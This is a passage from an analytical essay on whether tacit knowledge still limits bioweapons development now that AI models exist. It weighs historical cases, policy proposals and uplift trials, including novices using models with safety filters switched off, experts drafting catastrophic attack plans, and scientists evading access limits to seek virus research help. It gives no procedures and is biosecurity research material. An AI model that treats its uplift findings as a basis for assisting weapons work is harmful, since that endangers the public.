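Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out a bombing in 2011. He had no real scientific training, but he completed a series of difficult chemical procedures using what he found on the internet. His notes record how he chose between methods and dealt with unexpected failures. They say that what he did was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They also asked three AI models from 2024 to guide a user through a demanding virology task, and judged the guidance accurate.

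The Norwegian case counts against the view that complicated technical work always takes formal training or a team. But it comes from chemistry, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument starts from the difference between chemicals and living things. Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical weapon but failed to make a biological one. A long procedure with stable ingredients may well be easier than a short one with ingredients that change, so the complexity of the steps alone is not enough to judge which is harder. The Norwegian case is also a single success, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up.

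The test of the models has a different limitation. Accurate guidance is evidence against the view that models are too unreliable to be dangerous, but it doesn't show that a beginner could follow the guidance. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley already says that a novice would struggle even with error-free instructions.

In the Georgetown article, she replies to unnamed analysts who define tacit knowledge narrowly, as techniques and tips that people can readily make explicit with better tools. The description closely fits Brent and McKelvey, whose paper had been out for months. She grants that some tacit knowledge is like this but objects that the analysts treat it as the only kind. Some skills are unconscious, so experts cannot describe them to anyone, including the people who write the texts that models learn from. A team's communal knowledge also tends to disappear when its members separate, so even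 interviewing each of them would not recover it.

Each side's definition makes its conclusion a little too easy to reach. If knowledge stops being tacit as soon as somebody writes it down, then tacit knowledge can never block a user who has enough of it in writing. Every failure confirms the importance of tacit knowledge if the term means whatever was missing when an attempt failed. Neither definition can settle the questions that matter, which are how much remains unsaid after a patient expert or a model has explained all that can be explained, and whether a particular task needs the remainder.

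### Weeks or years?

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, takes up this question of which skills a task needs in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, published in October 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, by their and their co-authors' count. They cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book as an example of how broadly people use the term "tacit knowledge", which can cover anything from handling a basic instrument to the "tricks of the trade" behind an obscure procedure. They think that using one term for all of this makes it look like a single high barrier, so they sort it by how long it takes to learn.

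| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers for novices, who would usually need mentors to acquire them. But they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the skills at the top. If so, expert judgment could take years to learn and still not prevent misuse.

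Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are common, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year, and teenagers who have edited bacteria at home. These figures do show that ordinary laboratory competence is not rare. They are weaker evidence about someone starting alone, because students on degree courses have teachers, working equipment and classmates who can tell them what went wrong. But a country with that many biology graduates has many people who are no longer novices in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's terms, and her argument is least reassuring about them.

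Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has not answered the SecureBio post, which appeared after her article, but the two conflict on at least two points. Her account of Stepnogorsk makes adaptation to local conditions unavoidable, while the SecureBio table lists it among the slower skills that the simplest misuse supposedly doesn't require. They also differ on what teams know. Jia and colleagues list communal knowledge as a type of tacit knowledge, but say it can in principle consist of the same unwritten judgment and muscle memory that individuals have. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats it as separate from, and more than, the sum of what the members know. If she is right, a table of individual learning times leaves out part of the barrier.

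### What kind of attack?

Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides picturing different attacks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pictures a weapons program. In the Georgetown article she criticizes assessments that stop at the design of an agent, because an agent alone is not a weapon, a point she also makes in her answer about Sverdlovsk. Each later stage requires different skills, and the agent can spoil at any of them. The American and Soviet programs sometimes could not overcome contamination. Somebody also has to make the stages fit together, and an assessment of a single stage misses that work.

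Her critics worry about a contagious agent. Because it would spread from person to person, a small amount might do what a large stockpile does in a military program, and several of the later stages would matter much less. Most of the failures in her histories involved agents such as anthrax, which does not spread this way, so quantity and delivery were essential. The Soviet smallpox weapon is an exception, but its makers also wanted military quantities, and in her chapter she lists scale-up among the major challenges that occupied the Vector institute for five years.

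The debate mainly depends on whether the attack people fear needs a full weapons program or only a small amount of a contagious agent. In the first case, a model that helps with the early laboratory work removes one obstacle out of many, and the record of failed programs is a good guide. In the second, most of that record concerns problems the attacker would not have. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's mass-casualty standard for a working weapon doesn't settle the question, because it specifies the result and not how the attacker achieves it. Her article doesn't discuss the contagious case separately.

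She could reply that people can fail even at the early work, as Aum did, and that living agents are unpredictable at that stage too. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, in another chapter of the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, argue that pathogens capable of causing a pandemic are too uncontrollable to be of use for attack or deterrence. That is a good reason for a government to avoid them. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane point out in the same volume that groups with apocalyptic beliefs may not care, and conclude that the way to stop them is to limit what they can do. The SecureBio argument therefore applies to only a small set of attackers, but deterrence is unlikely to stop them.

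The matter is hard to settle in public because explaining in detail why the simplest route needs only basic skills would help people take it. Outsiders therefore have to judge that claim partly on trust.

### Policy

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to make it harder for bioweapons programs to build expertise and connect their stages of work. Although she thinks materials are not the main barrier, she favors export controls. She argues that they force a covert program to buy from many suppliers, and the purchases may not work together. The program then has to do extra research, which exposes the gaps in its knowledge. She would also expand American and United Nations assistance to countries with weak controls.

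She also wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, and thinks they would be worthwhile even if inspectors never caught anyone. The prospect of a visit has led weapons programs to stop work, move equipment and destroy stocks. Such interruptions are especially damaging in biology, because living agents may not survive a move and a team can lose knowledge while it is idle. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing in part that nobody could verify the treaty. In her view this missed the point, because even a poor inspection disrupts a weapons program's work.

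Both measures work best against organizations that have suppliers, premises and stocks. They would do less to stop a trained person with a job in a legitimate laboratory. In a forthcoming book described in Pandora Report, Chris Quillen, a 2025 doctoral graduate of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's program, argues that scientists, more than leaders, drive terrorist efforts to make chemical and biological weapons. He says governments should target these scientists as combatants, as they do bomb makers.

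Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks governments not to begin by regulating AI. She fears that rules based on worst cases will hold back useful research and repeat the waste that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. One of her examples is BioWatch, a network of sensors that was still producing false alarms after two decades. She proposes that the National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health work with scientists who use AI and record what AI helps them do, where they get stuck and how they solve the problem. This would provide valuable evidence about trained people but little about novices, who are at the center of her argument.

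Arnold and Mauroni also want more data, so they suggest that AI companies pay for a University of Maryland database that lost its government funding in 2024. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents involving non-state groups. They also suggest that Anthropic add biological weapons experts to its national security council.

Those who doubt the tacit knowledge barrier focus more on testing the models and restricting access to them. Brent and McKelvey call for benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that cover every element a technical project needs to succeed. Developers could use the results to make a model safer before releasing it. According to the University of Virginia post, they also support limits on access to the most powerful models and to sensitive laboratory capabilities. An earlier version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase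 biological weapons risk*, criticizes existing benchmarks for overlooking the help models give to both skilled people and beginners. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's proposed study of working scientists might help fill that gap.

A government could adopt both sets of policies. The dispute is over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants the studies to come before any rules, whereas Brent and McKelvey warned in June 2025 that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to make a difference.

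## What do experiments with AI in biology show about the thesis?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to teach themselves work that resembles making a virus from scratch. The virus was harmless. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were novices in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's terms or slightly better.

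The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. All participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of goals, and an inventory that included useless materials, but no protocol or teacher. They could try each task as often as they liked. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer.

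The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2 percent), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, from the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. It is so wide because only nine people succeeded. With two more successes, the LLM group would have been ahead. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. So the result is good evidence against a huge effect, such as a tenfold one, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

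The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the LLM group would finish, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 percent. Much like the Russian scientist in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interview, people who knew the field had underestimated how hard the work would be for beginners.

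The researchers overestimated the difficulty of one task, cell culture, which meant keeping human cells alive and healthy over several generations. They had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique, and how to recognize healthy cells by eye, from a mentor. But 55 percent of the internet group and 69 percent of the LLM group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant, with 62.5 percent of the internet group and 80 percent of the LLM group succeeding, but that comparison leaves out the dropouts and is one of several the researchers made. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner.

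The cell culture result fits the thesis poorly whether or not the models helped. Judging whether cells "look happy" is one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own examples of tacit knowledge, and more than half of the beginners learned enough of it in eight weeks with no one beside them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video shows a skill without putting it into words, so it may replace some of the contact with an expert that she considers necessary. But a video cannot give learners feedback on their own work, and most participants failed the harder tasks.

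Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks for a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with LLMs also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This looks like a modest benefit, but the researchers had not planned the pooled analysis, and its range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The trial is a good test of her claim that documents are not enough. About 94 percent of the participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and access to the public internet. But nine people succeeded without a mentor in 156 hours of work, and more time might have helped others. The researchers made the work easier than it would be outside the trial by supplying the equipment and materials, simplifying some of the tasks, and not asking anyone to combine the tasks into one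 continuous project.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

A low success rate doesn't show why people failed. One core task began with a choice that participants could make on a computer before any laboratory work. In the original coding, 56 people in the LLM group chose correctly, and 12 of them (21 percent) then succeeded in the laboratory. On those figures, the hands-on work stopped most people.

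Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked the figures against the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many people whom the trial had coded as correct had requested a mix of right and wrong items and then used the wrong ones. Others had the right items but used the wrong method. Only 29 people made a choice in their final attempt that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41 percent, about twice the original rate.

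The models had often given participants the wrong answer, and Hong and colleagues saw the same problem in the chat transcripts. Participants with LLMs submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Some of the failures that looked like a lack of hands-on skill were therefore due to bad advice.

Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 17 failed at the hands-on stage, so Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate there "could be as high as 41%". There are good reasons to treat that figure as a ceiling. Those who chose correctly were probably more careful or better at questioning the models, which would tend to help them in the laboratory too, and those who chose wrongly might have failed there anyway. The figure also covers only the LLM group, so it measures how hard the laboratory work was, not how much the models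 helped.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could accept these findings, since she already argues that novices cannot judge a model's advice. Over the weeks, people who used the models came to think less of their help, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

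A repeat of the trial with current models would therefore be a much better test of her argument. If novices got sound advice and still failed at the same rate, the likely reason would be a lack of hand skill. If their success rate rose sharply, what held novices back in 2025 was largely a lack of information. In its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, commits to repeating the method, but no second set of results appears to have been public by early December 2026.

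In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, some forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a larger, fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expect other obstacles to offset much of the gain, though a doubling would still be very serious.

### Tests on a computer

AI models looked far more impressive on written tests than they later did in the laboratory. The best-known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks for practical help with experiments that have gone wrong. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial's participants used o3, among other models, a few months later.

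Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people with models of the same generation on eight sets of biology problems. Novices with only the internet were right about 5 percent of the time, and novices with LLMs about 17 percent. That is a large gain, a little more than threefold, though the novices with LLMs were still wrong most of the time. The researchers report it as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' chance of being right divided by their chance of being wrong.

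On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 percent without LLMs and 28 percent with them, while experts without LLMs scored 22 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the novices' performance, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Only ten people, all from outside science, took the written tests. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, so the novices probably contributed little biology of their own.

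Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", and cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book for it. Their results support this conclusion better for specialized expertise than for tacit knowledge, because a question with a written answer can test only knowledge that somebody has managed to write down. That includes tips that experts rarely publish. If models have learned many of these, they can supply part of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says people learn only from each other.

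Troubleshooting questions also test only part of the task, because whoever wrote them had already noticed that something was wrong and decided which details mattered. At the bench, a novice has to do this himself, and if he leaves out the important detail, even an excellent model may give him the wrong answer.

Everyone who attempted one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, received the key published paper, and the LLM group did no better than the internet group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, because participants had the paper, they needed to read rather than search for information. This would fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that models mainly supply explicit knowledge, but the result is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions and some models refused to help with it.

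Models of the same generation thus more than tripled accuracy on written problems but had a small, uncertain effect in the laboratory. The participants and tasks differed, so the gap between these results is not an exact measure of tacit knowledge. Still, it is a good reason not to infer laboratory success from a test score. This gap between test scores and laboratory success is the main theme of a review that the data scientist Stephen Turner announced in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner 2026).

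### Trained biologists

Anthropic has run trials of its Claude models with people who know much more. In one, described in the April 2026 system card (a report on the model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The graders judged that even the best plan was not fully viable. In an earlier trial, in late 2025, access to Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled PhD-level biologists' scores on a written virology task.

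This doesn't contradict Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose idea of absorptive capacity implies that trained people should get more out of a model than beginners. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published in January 2024, is one of the few to test both groups on the same tasks. Experts gained 0.88 points out of ten in accuracy and students gained 0.25. This fits that prediction, but neither gain was statistically significant and the model is now very old.

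The trials show that a model improves experts' written plans. This result can fit Ouagrham-Gormley's theory and still be bad news, because her argument is least reassuring about trained people. But the trials graded only the plans, so they leave open whether a model spares experts any of the failed experiments that she says they must still go through. None of the published trials appears to have tested trained biologists at the bench with and without a model, which is a strange gap given how many people on both sides of the debate think trained biologists are the greater danger.

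Newer models are considerably stronger. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, the company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It does not think the model can replace rare experts, whom it calls "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". Anthropic's view is therefore close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's on new weapons but much less reassuring on known ones. Both are judgments about what a model could do, held with some uncertainty, and not results of a trial in which novices succeeded.

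### Automation

If software and machines did more of the work, the user's skill would matter less. Specialized biological design software normally takes training to operate. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of actions on a computer, could operate it for the user. Many of the seven models they tested were right about 80 percent of the time when asked which tool suited a given function, but did worse when the question included a realistic scenario. The agents could run two such tools, but most could not do so consistently, and they often failed because they mishandled data. This is partial de-skilling at the design stage, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the least difficult stage.

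OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. The model proposed changes, scientists tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. It thus took part in the trial and error that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards as the source of tacit knowledge. But it depended on people who could do the experiments properly and report the results accurately. Nobody has shown that a novice could take their place, or that a robot could do so across the many different tasks of a weapons program.

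### Who has asked for help?

Experiments don't show who tries to misuse these models, but Anthropic published some evidence in September 2026, in a report on misuse it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the report's five biological cases, all of which involved scientists seeking help with research on viruses or toxins that could have supported weapons work. One group had ties to a military research institute, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, writes that Anthropic blocked the group's request for help with a grant application.

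In the same report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says that sophisticated cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but it describes nothing similar in biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect this difference, since a model can carry out a cyberattack itself but cannot handle living material. However, the list cannot show how many novices tried, or confirm that only trained people benefit from a model, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical. None of the biological cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

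The cases may not concern weapons. Gregory Koblentz, who like Ben Ouagrham-Gormley works on biodefense at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from this evidence whether the research was linked to a state weapons program. Some of the scientists had hidden their location or used intermediaries, possibly to keep their work secret, or possibly because they worked in countries where Claude is unavailable and wanted the best tool for their careers. The report also gives no evidence of how much the models improved anyone's laboratory work.

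### Teams, secrecy and the later stages

The table sets this evidence against her claims.

| Evidence | Models | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial | Mid-2025 | Whether novices can do early laboratory work from written and video sources, and whether LLMs help |
| Reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Whether bad advice or hand skill stopped them |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Whether LLMs supply explicit knowledge to novices |
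| Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists | Late 2025 to spring 2026 | Whether trained people can use a model's knowledge in planning |
| Lee and colleagues | Frontier models in a 2026 report | Whether agents can replace skill with design software |
| Anthropic's misuse cases | December 2025 to August 2026, excluding its strongest models | Who seeks help, but not what they gain |

Most of the evidence concerns individuals working alone and the early stages of the work. In the Active Site trial, the researchers blocked email and messaging and had everyone work independently to isolate the effect of the models, so the trial could not test the role of communal knowledge, trust or management. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, small groups wrote attack plans but did no laboratory work. The plans written with the models of that time did not differ significantly from those written without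 them.

No public study appears to test whether AI helps a team that has to work in secret, or whether it helps anyone with scale-up or weaponization. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's histories are most informative about these problems, so the experiments have neither confirmed nor refuted the organizational half of her theory. A realistic trial of scale-up or weaponization would be dangerous, but researchers could study secrecy more safely. They could give several teams the same harmless laboratory project, forbid members of some teams to share information with each other, and see whether an AI model made up for the lost help from colleagues.
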